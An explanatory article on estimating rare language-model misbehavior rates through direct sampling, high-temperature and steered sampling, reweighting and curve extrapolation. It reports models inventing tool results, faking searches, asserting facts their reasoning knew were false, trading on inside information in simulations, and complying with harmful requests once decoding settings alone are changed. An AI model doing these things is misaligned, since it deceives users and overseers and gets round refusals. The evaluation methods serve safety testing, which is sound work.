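# Estimating rare language-model misbehavior at deployed settings from high-temperature and steered sampling

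## The rate in question and the limits of direct sampling

A language model generates text partly by chance, so sending the same prompt twice usually produces two different responses. Most of this variation is harmless, but a model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times may comply on the thousandth try, and a model that nearly always reports its work honestly may occasionally invent a result. Developers and outside evaluators want to know how often this happens before the model is released. They can count cases directly if the behavior is common, but if it is rare enough, even the largest practical test will probably contain none. In that case, they change the model or its sampling settings to make the behavior more frequent, measure the rate there, and use it to calculate the rate for the model and settings that users will get.

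The quantity to estimate is the *misbehavior rate*, the probability that a response shows a defined unwanted behavior. Four things determine it: the model, the prompts, the decoding settings (the rules that turn the model's probabilities into text) and the judge (a classifier, usually another language model, that decides whether a response counts as misbehavior).

Each of the four can change the rate a lot. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, reports that GPT-5.2 misstated or invented tool results in 65 of every 100,000 responses and its successor GPT-5.4 in 207, according to the same judge, though the mix of user traffic had shifted. The wording of the prompt can matter far more. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Microsoft's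 Phi-4 gives a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes slightly less than once in a million tries. For the worst of 25 paraphrases of that question, the estimate is 19%. The judge in that paper gives each response one of five scores from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counts as harmful. A cut-off of 0.5 would define a different behavior with a rate at least as high.

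### From logits to a response

Decoding settings need some explanation, since most of the methods for estimating rare misbehavior work by changing them or by correcting for a change.

A model writes its response one *token* at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of one, chosen from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes a raw score, the *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and what it has written so far. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, the sampler draws a token according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with that token added. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Even GPT-2, a small, old model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10^47 possible ten-token outputs (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative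 Unalignment*). The misbehavior rate has to be estimated because nobody can list every possible response and add up the probabilities of the bad ones.

*Temperature* is the number by which the sampler divides the logits before converting them into probabilities. At temperature 1, the sampler uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution, so unlikely tokens come up more often, and lowering it sharpens the distribution. In the limit of temperature zero, the sampler always takes the most probable token, which is called *greedy decoding*. Many systems also apply *truncation*, a rule that sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero before sampling. Top-p truncation keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.9, and discards the rest. Min-p truncation discards every token whose probability is below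 a chosen fraction of the top token's. The *deployed settings* are the combination of temperature, truncation and other sampling rules that the model's users get.

A misbehavior rate is of little use without its decoding settings, because changing them can change the rate greatly. Suppose that, at temperature 1, a model answering a dangerous request picks a first token that leads away from refusal once in 10,000 tries, and then gives usable help one time in ten. The misbehavior rate along this route is 1 in 100,000. Now add top-p truncation at 0.9. The refusing tokens hold 99.99% of the probability at the first step, so the sampler will almost certainly discard the compliant ones, in which case the rate along this route is exactly zero. Under greedy decoding, the prompt has one fixed response, so its misbehavior rate is either 0 or 1. Decoding settings can also raise the rate. Angell and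 colleagues point to earlier work in which searching over decoding settings alone was enough to get models to answer unsafe prompts.

### One prompt or many

For a single prompt $c$, the definition is

$$p(c) = \Pr_{x \sim M(\cdot \mid c)}[\,h(x, c) = 1\,]$$

where $M$ is the model at its deployed settings, $x$ is a response drawn from it, and $h$ is the judge, which returns 1 for misbehavior and 0 otherwise. All the chance lies in the sampling of tokens. Angell and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both work with this quantity, and it is the right one for a question such as how likely the model is to comply with this particular request for a forged passport.

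Users send many different prompts, though, and for them the relevant rate is the average of $p(c)$ over some distribution $D$ of prompts:

$$p_D = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}[\,p(c)\,].$$

$p_D$ averages over both the prompts that arrive and the responses the model gives to them, and very different situations can give the same average. It is 1 in 100,000 if every prompt carries that risk, but also if 999 prompts out of 1,000 are perfectly safe and the model misbehaves 1% of the time on the remaining one. An evaluator who finds the bad prompts in the second situation has nearly solved the problem, whereas in the first there are no bad prompts to find. Because risk can vary this much between prompts, 10,000 responses to one prompt are no substitute for responses to 10,000 prompts.

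The choice of $D$ deserves as much scrutiny as the choice of judge. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) always use greedy decoding, so each prompt has one fixed response and the probability comes entirely from the prompts. They generate the prompts mathematically from the token representations of a second model. This makes the distribution explicit and reproducible and lets them compare models on equal terms, but they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment, where prompts come from a different distribution.

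### The arithmetic of direct sampling

The obvious way to measure a misbehavior rate is *direct sampling*, which statisticians call naive Monte Carlo. The evaluator draws $n$ responses at the deployed settings, counts the *hits* (the responses that the judge marks as the misbehavior) and divides by $n$. The estimate is right on average, and the method requires no access to the model's internals. For common behaviors, there is little reason to use another method.

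The trouble is the number of samples when the rate $p$ is small. If the samples are independent, the chance that $n$ of them contain no hit is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

With $n = 1/p$ samples, the expected number of hits is one, but the chance of getting none is still 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% requires $np = \ln 20 \approx 3$, so an evaluator needs about $3/p$ samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

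One hit proves that the behavior is possible and leaves its frequency wide open. The number of hits has mean $np$ and, for small $p$, a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{np}$, so the relative standard error of the estimated rate is about $1/\sqrt{np}$. Getting this down to 10% takes 100 hits and hence about $100/p$ samples. (Even then, the usual 95% interval extends roughly 20% to either side.)

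The first formula can also be used to bound $p$ when an evaluator has drawn $n$ samples and seen no hits. Setting $(1-p)^n$ to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives about $3/n$. Any higher rate would have produced at least one hit with more than 95% probability, so $3/n$ is a 95% upper bound. After 10,000 clean responses, the bound is 3 in 10,000, but the true rate could be far lower. That result is reasonably consistent with a true rate of 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 5 billion.

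For a behavior with a rate of 1 in 100,000, an evaluator needs 300,000 samples for a 95% chance of at least one hit and 10 million for a relative error of 10%. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) puts the requirement at around a million samples. This is a reasonable compromise, because a million samples yield ten hits on average and a relative error of 32%, so the estimate will usually be within a factor of two. These figures are for one prompt. An evaluator who wanted 10% precision on each of 300 prompts would need to generate 3 billion responses and have the judge read them all.

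Such rates matter in practice. Liu and colleagues cite over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. If a behavior occurred in one message per million at that volume, users would encounter it about 2,500 times a day. The table shows the same calculation for a range of rates.

| Misbehavior rate | Samples for a 95% chance of one hit | Samples for 10% relative error | Occurrences a day in 2.5 billion messages |
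|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million | 250,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million | 25,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 million | 2,500 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 billion | 250 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 100 billion | 2.5 |

The last column assumes that the rate is an average over all messages. A model that complies with one bomb-making request in a million would misbehave far less often than 2,500 times a day, because hardly any of the 2.5 billion daily messages ask about bombs. An evaluator would still need about as many responses as ChatGPT gives in an hour to measure a rate of one in a million to within 10%. For a rate of one in a billion, the evaluator would need more than a full day of ChatGPT's responses just to have a good chance of seeing the behavior at all.

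The rate at which direct sampling becomes impractical depends on the budget. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes it as computationally infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. That is hard to dispute at 1 in a billion, but it seems too strong at 1 in 100,000, because generating 300,000 short responses from a small model is a modest job and OpenAI has graded more conversations than that.

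### What 10,000 tries per request turned up

Angell and colleagues sampled directly on a scale that few evaluations attempt. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark for testing whether models refuse. One asks how to write a deceptive email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. None of the requests used a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's refusals. They tested five small, openly available models whose developers had trained them for safety. Each model gave one response to each request under greedy decoding and 10,000 at temperature 1, and the benchmark's own judge scored them all.

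| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With more samples per request, the number of requests that drew a harmful response rose from one to 56 for Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, and from five to roughly three quarters of the set for Llama-3.1-8B. The ranking also changed. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it gave them to more. Someone comparing the two models using one response per request would not have seen this reversal.

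The right-hand column counts requests for which the judge flagged at least one of 10,000 responses, so it is not a misbehavior rate. A request counts the same whether the model complied once or 5,000 times. The sampler also changed between the two columns, from greedy decoding to temperature 1, and some of the rise would presumably have shown up after a few dozen responses. Judge errors can inflate the right-hand column too. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of perfectly safe requests would be counted there. The large differences between models suggest that false alarms are not the main cause of the rise, since that error rate would have put Olmo well above its 17.9%, but they may well account for some of it.

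Even 10,000 samples per request can miss rare behavior. If a model's true rate on some request is 1 in 100,000, the chance of a hit in 10,000 tries is less than 10%. For the quarter of requests on which Llama-3.1-8B produced nothing harmful, the $3/n$ bound for each is 3 in 10,000, and 10,000 samples are too few to distinguish a rate just below that from zero. Estimates based on only a few hits are also imprecise. Ten hits in 10,000 samples give an estimate of 1 in 1,000, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. The sampling took over 3 million responses per model, from small models that answer without lengthy reasoning beforehand. The exact percentages shouldn't be applied to the larger systems that most people use, but those systems can also look safe on a request when an evaluator asks once and comply when someone asks thousands of times.

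### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The most ambitious published attempt to measure misbehavior by direct sampling over realistic prompts is the *deployment simulation* of Williams and colleagues. They take conversations from a recent deployment, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and have an unreleased model write the next response. Judges with fixed instructions then check that response for 20 kinds of misbehavior, from harassment to false claims of having completed a task. The share of responses flagged is used to forecast the rate after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI can check the forecast by running the same judges on real traffic.

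The study covered about 1.3 million conversations across four releases, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of three earlier models. GPT-5.4's measured rates in real use ranged from 2.2 per 100,000 responses, for stating in its reasoning that it was being tested, to 322 per 100,000, for presenting facts that its own reasoning indicated were untrue. OpenAI's accompanying post, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median error of the company's forecasts was a factor of 1.5. That is accurate enough to be useful, and it is not obvious that behaviors in this range require a more sophisticated method.

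Direct sampling reaches its limits below that range, and OpenAI is fairly open about this. For kinds of misbehavior that nobody has yet thought to look for, Williams and colleagues set in advance a detection threshold of about 2.86 in 100,000, or 1 in 35,000. They assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample of 700,000 responses. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and a 5% total risk of missing one, or 0.5% for each. A count that averages 20 has about a 0.5% chance of falling below ten, and 20 cases in 700,000 responses gives the threshold rate. The threshold therefore requires many more responses than the $3/p$ rule, but it still depends on the assumption that an automated audit would notice ten cases among 700,000.

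For behaviors already on the list, OpenAI states that its approach cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The post doesn't derive the figure, but it is close to the 1 in about 233,000 that the $3/p$ rule gives for 700,000 samples. Estimates become unreliable even before rates get that low. The judges found extremist content in 0.8 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 responses, which is one or two responses in a sample of around 200,000, so one more or one fewer would have changed the rate drastically.

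If failures are rarer than that, the sample will probably contain none to count. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to contain. By the formula above, the simulation has just under a 10% chance of containing at least one such failure, and it would need 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance.

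More samples would not fix every error, either. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between their simulated environment and the real one. A larger sample would have estimated the simulated rate more precisely, but it would not have removed the error caused by those differences.

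### Two ways of calculating back

For failures too rare to show up in direct sampling, Williams and colleagues suggest skewing the sample to make misbehavior more likely, then correcting for the skew. They discuss skewing the choice of conversations, but the same idea applies to the model and its decoding settings. An evaluator can raise the temperature, or alter the model's internal workings to push it toward misbehavior, and failures that would have taken a million samples to find may appear in a few hundred. The failure rate in those samples is far higher than the deployed rate, and the difficulty is estimating one from the other.

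One way to estimate the deployed rate from samples drawn at altered settings is to reweight them. An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can weight each hit by how likely the response is at the deployed settings, divided by how likely it was at the altered ones. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 altered samples are hits, and that each of those responses is 20,000 times less likely at the deployed settings. Each hit then counts as 1/20,000, and the estimated rate is 200/1,000 × 1/20,000, or 1 in 100,000. Direct sampling would need 300,000 samples for a fair chance of one hit. Real weights vary, and much of the work on the method aims to keep a few huge ones from dominating the estimate. Angell and colleagues reweight responses from a version of the model that they have steered toward harmful answers, and Yang and colleagues reweight responses from a version whose parameters they have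 changed.

The other way is to measure the misbehavior rate at several settings where hits are plentiful, such as a series of high temperatures, then fit a curve to the results and extend it to the deployed setting. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes a related method that extends a fitted curve over the number of queries instead of over temperature, from a few thousand test queries to the millions that a deployed model might receive. Extrapolating over temperature requires only counts of hits, so evaluators who cannot see the model's probabilities can use it. But they have to trust that the curve keeps its shape near the deployed setting, where hits are too rare for them to check it.

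## How temperature changes the chance of misbehavior

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to make rare behavior more common. It requires changing only one number in the sampler, with no access to the model's internals, and both methods of estimating the rate at deployed settings can start from the resulting responses. How much more common a behavior becomes depends on how likely it was to begin with, and on some prompts a higher temperature makes it rarer.

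### The gap between two tokens

The sampler converts logits into probabilities with a formula called the *softmax*. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Every token has the same sum in its denominator, so the sum cancels out of the ratio between any two probabilities. If token $i$ has a logit that lies a gap $g$ below the top token's, then

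$$\frac{p_i(T)}{p_{\text{top}}(T)} = e^{-g/T}.$$

This ratio is the token's odds relative to the top token. Suppose a model nearly always refuses a certain request. Its top first token begins a refusal, and the token that begins a compliant answer has a logit 12 lower. The compliant token's odds are about 1 in 163,000 at temperature 1 and about 1 in 400 at temperature 2. The table gives the odds for this gap and for two smaller ones.

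| Gap $g$ | $T = 0.7$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 1.5$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.057 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| 6 | $1.9 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-3}$ | 0.018 | 0.050 |
| 12 | $3.6 \times 10^{-8}$ | $6.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-3}$ |

Going from temperature 1 to 2 multiplies the odds by about 400 for a gap of 12, by 20 for a gap of 6 and by less than 3 for a gap of 2. Raising the temperature therefore increases the odds of the rarest tokens most, which helps an evaluator who wants to see rare behavior. Lowering the temperature has the opposite effect. If users get the model at temperature 0.7, the token with a gap of 12 is about 170 times less likely than at temperature 1, so an evaluator who tests at 1 and reports the result as the deployed rate will overstate it by that factor.

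A route to misbehavior may need several unlikely tokens, in which case their logit gaps add up. Three tokens that each have a logit 4 below the top token's are as unlikely together as a single token with a logit 12 below, and raising the temperature increases their joint odds by the same factor.

All this assumes that the misbehaving token has a lower logit than the refusing token. If its logit is instead higher by 2, and no other token matters, the model complies 88% of the time at temperature 1 and 73% at temperature 2. With only two options, raising the temperature moves both probabilities toward 50%. The average rate of misbehavior over a set of prompts can therefore rise or fall, depending on how many of them the model usually refuses.

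### The limit at temperature zero

For any token with a gap above zero, $e^{-g/T}$ approaches zero as $T$ does. At a temperature of 0.01, a token with a gap of 0.1 has odds of about 1 in 22,000. The limit is greedy decoding, where a single prompt's misbehavior rate is 0 or 1 unless two tokens tie for most likely.

Greedy decoding gives one response per prompt, so the greedy rate is the share of prompts whose response is misbehavior. This can be far from the rate at other temperatures. If a model misbehaves 1% of the time on every prompt at temperature 1, its greedy rate is probably zero. If it misbehaves 60% of the time on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest, its rate at temperature 1 is 0.6%, and its greedy rate may well be 1%.

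Real systems only approximate the zero-temperature limit, where the random seed (the number that starts the sampler's random choices) should make no difference. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four openly available models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, repeating each request with five seeds at each of four temperatures. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73.4% of the requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Larsen suggests the likely cause is rounding error, which can vary with how a graphics processor groups its calculations. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny error can change which one is chosen, and everything after it may differ.

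The judge also adds some noise. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical greedy responses to each of 154 requests, and for nine of those requests the judge labeled the identical responses inconsistently. A fractional rate on one prompt at temperature zero therefore reflects variation in the hardware or the judge, and neither follows the softmax formula.

### Heating tokens and heating whole responses

The softmax acts on one token at a time, so sampling every token at temperature 2 does not generally make a complete response's probability proportional to the square root of its original probability. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes the belief that low temperatures rescale the probabilities of complete responses in this way as a common misconception, and the belief is wrong at high temperatures for the same reason.

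Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Two equally likely endings can follow A, and only one can follow B, so the three complete responses have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

At temperature 2, a token-by-token sampler takes the square roots of A's and B's probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, to get 0.775 and 0.632, then rescales them to sum to one. This raises B's probability from 0.4 to 0.45. The probabilities of the endings after A and B don't change, because A's two endings are already equally likely and B has only one. Applying the same temperature to whole responses instead means taking the square roots of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which are 0.548, 0.548 and 0.632. After rescaling, B's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.37.

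*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short derivation of the general case. If $p(x)$ is the probability of response $x$ at temperature 1, token-by-token sampling at temperature $T$ produces it with probability

$$r(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{\prod_t Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_v p(v \mid x_{<t})^{1/T}$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before step $t$ and the sum for $Z_t$ runs over every possible next token $v$. Flattening whole responses would mean dividing $p(x)^{1/T}$ by one constant for all of them. Here each response has its own divisor, which depends on how spread out the next-token probabilities were at each step along the way. To reproduce the whole-response version, a sampler would have to know how varied the possible continuations of each candidate token are before choosing one, as *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*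 (2026) shows.

The difference could be large for refusals, because they tend to be much more uniform than compliant answers. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that 87 of the 91 refusals Qwen2.5-7B gave to harmful requests from one benchmark under greedy decoding began with "I'm sorry, but I". As an extreme case, imagine a model that refuses with probability 0.999, always in the same words, and otherwise gives one of 10,000 equally likely compliant answers, which differ from each other only after the first token. At temperature 2, the model would comply about 3% of the time with token-by-token sampling, but 76% of the time if whole responses were flattened, because each of the 10,000 compliant answers would gain probability separately. An evaluator who used the whole-response formula to interpret token-by-token samples would be wrong by a factor of 25, so any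 reweighting has to use the probabilities the sampler used.

### Routes that truncation closes

*When are likely answers right?* (2026) notes that temperature alone, unlike truncation, never makes a token impossible. Whether raising the temperature can bring back a token that truncation has removed depends on the truncation rule. If the sampler applies temperature before truncating, top-k truncation, which keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, discards the same tokens at every temperature, because temperature changes their probabilities but not their order. With $k = 20$, for example, the 21st most probable token can never be sampled.

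Min-p keeps more tokens as the temperature rises. If its cut-off is a fraction $m$ of the top token's probability, it keeps tokens with a gap of up to $T \ln(1/m)$. For $m = 0.1$, that limit is 2.3 at temperature 1 and 4.6 at temperature 2. It would keep the compliant token with a gap of 12 only at temperatures above 5.2.

Top-p sampling can make the compliance rate jump suddenly as temperature rises. Suppose that a refusing token's logit is 2 higher than a compliant token's, no other token matters, and top-p is set to 0.9. At temperature 0.7, the refusing token has 94.6% of the probability. Because this is more than 90%, the sampler discards the compliant token and the model never complies. At about temperature 0.91, the refusing token's share drops below 90%, the sampler keeps the compliant token, and the compliance rate jumps to 10%. The rate then rises smoothly to 12% at temperature 1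 and 27% at temperature 2. An evaluator who measured only at 1, 1.5 and 2 would see a smooth curve, and fitting it would probably predict a rate of several percent at 0.7, where the true rate is zero.

If the sampler truncates before applying the temperature, raising the temperature cannot bring back the discarded tokens. Kühn and Rosenow (2026) point out in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* that a token with zero probability stays at zero at every finite temperature.

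If the test and the deployed system use different truncation rules, the estimate can be too high or too low. A high-temperature sampler without truncation may produce some misbehaving outputs that users could never get, and these should have zero weight in the estimate. If the test uses top-k at 20 and the deployed system has no truncation, the test will miss every misbehaving output that includes a token ranked below the top 20.

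### Compliance up to temperature 1

The softmax formula suggests that raising the temperature should increase compliance with requests that a model nearly always refuses. Larsen tested something close to this at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, without truncation. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

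The models became less consistent at higher temperature. For each request, Larsen measured the share of the five responses that had the most common label. The average share fell from 0.977 at temperature zero to 0.942 at temperature 1.0, and the proportion of requests whose responses received more than one label rose from 7.8% to 19.4%. However, full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0% of responses.

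Larsen suggests that the highest-temperature responses may have been too incoherent to engage with the request, but doesn't measure coherence. *Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) provides some evidence against this. It gave three models short arithmetic problems with truncation off. The two models trained to follow instructions were about as accurate at temperature 1.0 as under greedy decoding (Mixtral-8x7B scored 30.3% and 30.4%, for instance), while the accuracy of a base model, which lacks that training, fell from 5.8% to 3.8%. All four of Larsen's models were trained to follow instructions. However, an answer to an arithmetic problem may be one number, whereas Larsen allowed up to 512 tokens, and a longer response has more chances to go wrong.

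The pull toward 50% may explain part of the result. Larsen's four models and 876 requests make 3,504 combinations, and only 454 of them produced any full compliance in 20 tries. For those 454, the median expected number of attempts to get compliance was two, so in about half of them the model complied around half the time or more. Most of the compliance in the experiment must therefore have come from requests that a model answered fairly often, and higher temperature tends to reduce compliance on such requests. An increase on requests with a compliance rate of one in a thousand would barely change the average.

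The effect may also differ between model families. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares harmfulness scores at temperatures 0 and 0.7 for several versions of Llama and Mistral models. The average score was always higher at 0.7 for the Llama versions, but temperature had no discernible effect for the Mistral versions.

### How heat destroys the text

The odds formula compares one token with the top token and ignores the tens of thousands of others in the vocabulary. Nearly all of these make no sense at any given point in a response, and a higher temperature raises their odds too. Each one may remain very unlikely, but together they can make up most of the probability.

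Suppose that at every step, 50,000 senseless tokens each have a logit 18 below the top token's. A compliant first token's logit is still 12 below the top token's. The answer is usable only if the next 100 tokens all make sense.

| Temperature | Odds of the compliant first token | Senseless tokens' share at each later step | Chance that 100 tokens all make sense | Chance of a usable compliant answer |
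|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.08% | 93% | $5.7 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 1.2 | $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1.5% | 22% | $9.8 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 1.5 | $3.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | 24% | $2 \times 10^{-12}$ | $6 \times 10^{-16}$ |

At temperature 1.2, the compliant opening is about seven times as likely as at temperature 1, but a usable answer is only 1.7 times as likely. At 1.5, almost a quarter of all tokens are senseless, and the chance of a usable answer is below one in a quadrillion. These figures overstate the effect on real text, because a reader can often understand a response with a few stray words in it. Even so, the chance of misbehavior that takes a long coherent response should also rise and then fall as temperature increases. Misbehavior that takes only a few words, such as an insult or a false "yes", should persist at higher temperatures.

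The temperature at which text becomes incoherent varies a great deal. In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026) sampled from a small base model with 160 million parameters. It produced repetitive text at low temperatures and incomprehensible text at high ones. The statistical links between distant words changed at a temperature of about 1, which they interpret as a phase transition, like the point at which a heated magnet loses its magnetism. Kühn and Rosenow looked for a similar transition in an artificial language with exactly known probabilities, and found only gradual change over the temperatures they tested. This disagreement matters when fitting a curve to high-temperature samples, because a curve fitted on one side of a sharp transition may not hold on the other.

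Truncation can delay the collapse, but the usual settings don't always do so. In a pilot, Howard and colleagues sampled from Llama-3.1-8B using only its default truncation rule, top-p at 0.9. Their detector flagged 70.5% of responses as degenerate at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at temperature 2.0. Top-p offers little protection once senseless tokens hold most of the probability, because the sampler has to keep many of them to reach 90%. For the main experiment, they switched this model to p-less sampling, a newer rule that adapts its cut-off to the shape of the distribution, and its text stayed coherent.

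Incoherent text is also hard for the judge to label. Howard and colleagues put degenerate responses in a separate category because their judges label them unreliably. If a judge marked even 1% of gibberish as harmful, high-temperature sampling would produce many false positives.

### Refusals at temperature 2

Researchers have known since 2023 that changing decoding settings alone can make a model comply with requests it usually refuses. Howard and colleagues measured how much of a model's usual refusal behavior remains at high temperature when truncation keeps the text readable.

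They tested seven models of up to 27 billion parameters on 2,650 prompts from three benchmarks. A model should refuse about half of these prompts. For each model, they found the prompts it refused under greedy decoding, then drew ten responses to each at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, with a limit of 128 tokens. They used a vote of three safety classifiers to decide whether each response was a refusal.

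At temperature 2.0, an average of 91.9% of responses across the models and benchmarks were still coherent refusals. The lowest figure was 84.0%, for Qwen3.8-27B on one benchmark. Refusals look less reliable over repeated attempts. The next table gives the share of refused prompts for which at least one of the ten responses was a coherent non-refusal.

| Model | $T = 1.0$ | $T = 1.5$ | $T = 2.0$ |
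|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

The figure rises with temperature for all seven models, as expected. The increases from temperature 1.0 to 2.0 are modest, ranging from about 1.5 times for Qwen2.5-7B to five times for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-7B has the highest figure at 1.0 and Llama-3.1-8B the lowest, which fits the rule that raising the temperature has the largest proportional effect on rare behavior, but the truncation rules differed between models and may account for some of the pattern. Llama-3.1-8B looks safer than Gemma-4-12B at 1.0 and 1.5 but slightly less safe at 2.0, so a comparison of two models at a high temperature may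 not hold at the deployed temperature.

A non-refusal is not necessarily misbehavior, because some of the refused prompts were harmless and a model can fail to refuse a dangerous request without giving any real help. For Qwen2.5-7B, Howard and colleagues report results on harmful prompts alone. The share of individual responses that were coherent non-refusals rose only from 4.3% at temperature 1.0 to 6.2% at 2.0. This model ran with top-p at 0.8 and top-k at 20, which probably excluded many of the tokens that could have led to non-refusals at the higher temperature.

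Raising the temperature had a much larger effect on how the model refused. On the same harmful prompts, the share of responses that opened with a standard refusal phrase fell from 72.5% to 47.3%, while less conventional refusals became more common. A judge that relied on stock phrases would count many of these as compliance and falsely show a steep rise in misbehavior. The three-classifier panel seems to have had a milder bias toward labeling responses as refusals. Three authors checked 50 responses by hand, and in all five cases where their majority disagreed with the panel, the panel had labeled a non-refusal as a refusal.

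Harmful output was rarer in Howard and colleagues' study, which used prompts that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. At temperature 2.0, the panel labeled between 0.72% and 1.40% of responses harmful, depending on the model. They conclude that the risk is low. But they give no matching figure for temperature 1.0, so it is unclear how much of the harmful output was due to the higher temperature, and occasional labeling errors by the panel could account for much of it. If the labels are correct, a rate of 1% would give an evaluator more than enough harmful responses to estimate the rate at deployed settings.

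Raising the temperature did not always reduce refusals. On the XSTest prompts that a model should refuse, Gemma-4-E2B refused 83.5% under greedy decoding and 85.1% at temperature 2.0, presumably because it sometimes refused prompts that it had answered under greedy decoding. Qwen3.8-27B refused less often at higher temperatures on all three benchmarks, but it also answered fewer of the harmless prompts. Both declines occurred partly because it produced degenerate text, which made up as much as 7.2% of its responses in one group.

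### Insider trading, deception and conformity

Most measurements of how temperature affects safety concern harmful requests, which a model can either refuse briefly or answer at length. Other kinds of misbehavior don't involve this choice, and the few available measurements of how higher temperatures affect them give conflicting results.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested models in a simulated trading scenario where they could act illegally on inside information, with 300 responses per model at each temperature. DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 5.3% of responses at temperature zero and 53.3% at 0.6, and the rate fell at higher temperatures. Qwen3 235B went from 1.7% to about 30%, and three other models stayed near zero at every temperature. An evaluator who had tested DeepSeek V3.1 only above 0.6 would have seen the rate rise as the temperature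 fell, and might have wrongly projected an even higher rate at zero.

The simple case of two competing tokens can explain a rise to about 50%, but not a fall afterward. Other continuations must have become more likely at the higher temperatures, though the figures don't show which ones. Libert and colleagues found that paraphrasing the scenario had an even larger effect than temperature, changing the rate of insider trading by up to 88.7 percentage points, compared with 48 for temperature.

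Two other studies found that temperature had almost no effect. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) tests OpenAI models for deception on harmless prompts, partly by comparing a model's answer to a question with its answer to a simpler follow-up. The scores for deceptive behavior and deceptive intention were largely the same at all temperatures from 0 to 1. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measures how a model's likelihood of adopting an opinion changes as more of the agents around it hold that opinion. For two models, the results were nearly identical at temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5.

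Flat results like these are weak evidence about rare misbehavior. When two options are equally likely, their odds stay even at every temperature. But when a token's logit is 12 below its alternative's, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 multiplies its odds by about 160,000. Studies of behavior common enough to count in a few hundred responses mostly cover small logit gaps, where temperature has the least effect.

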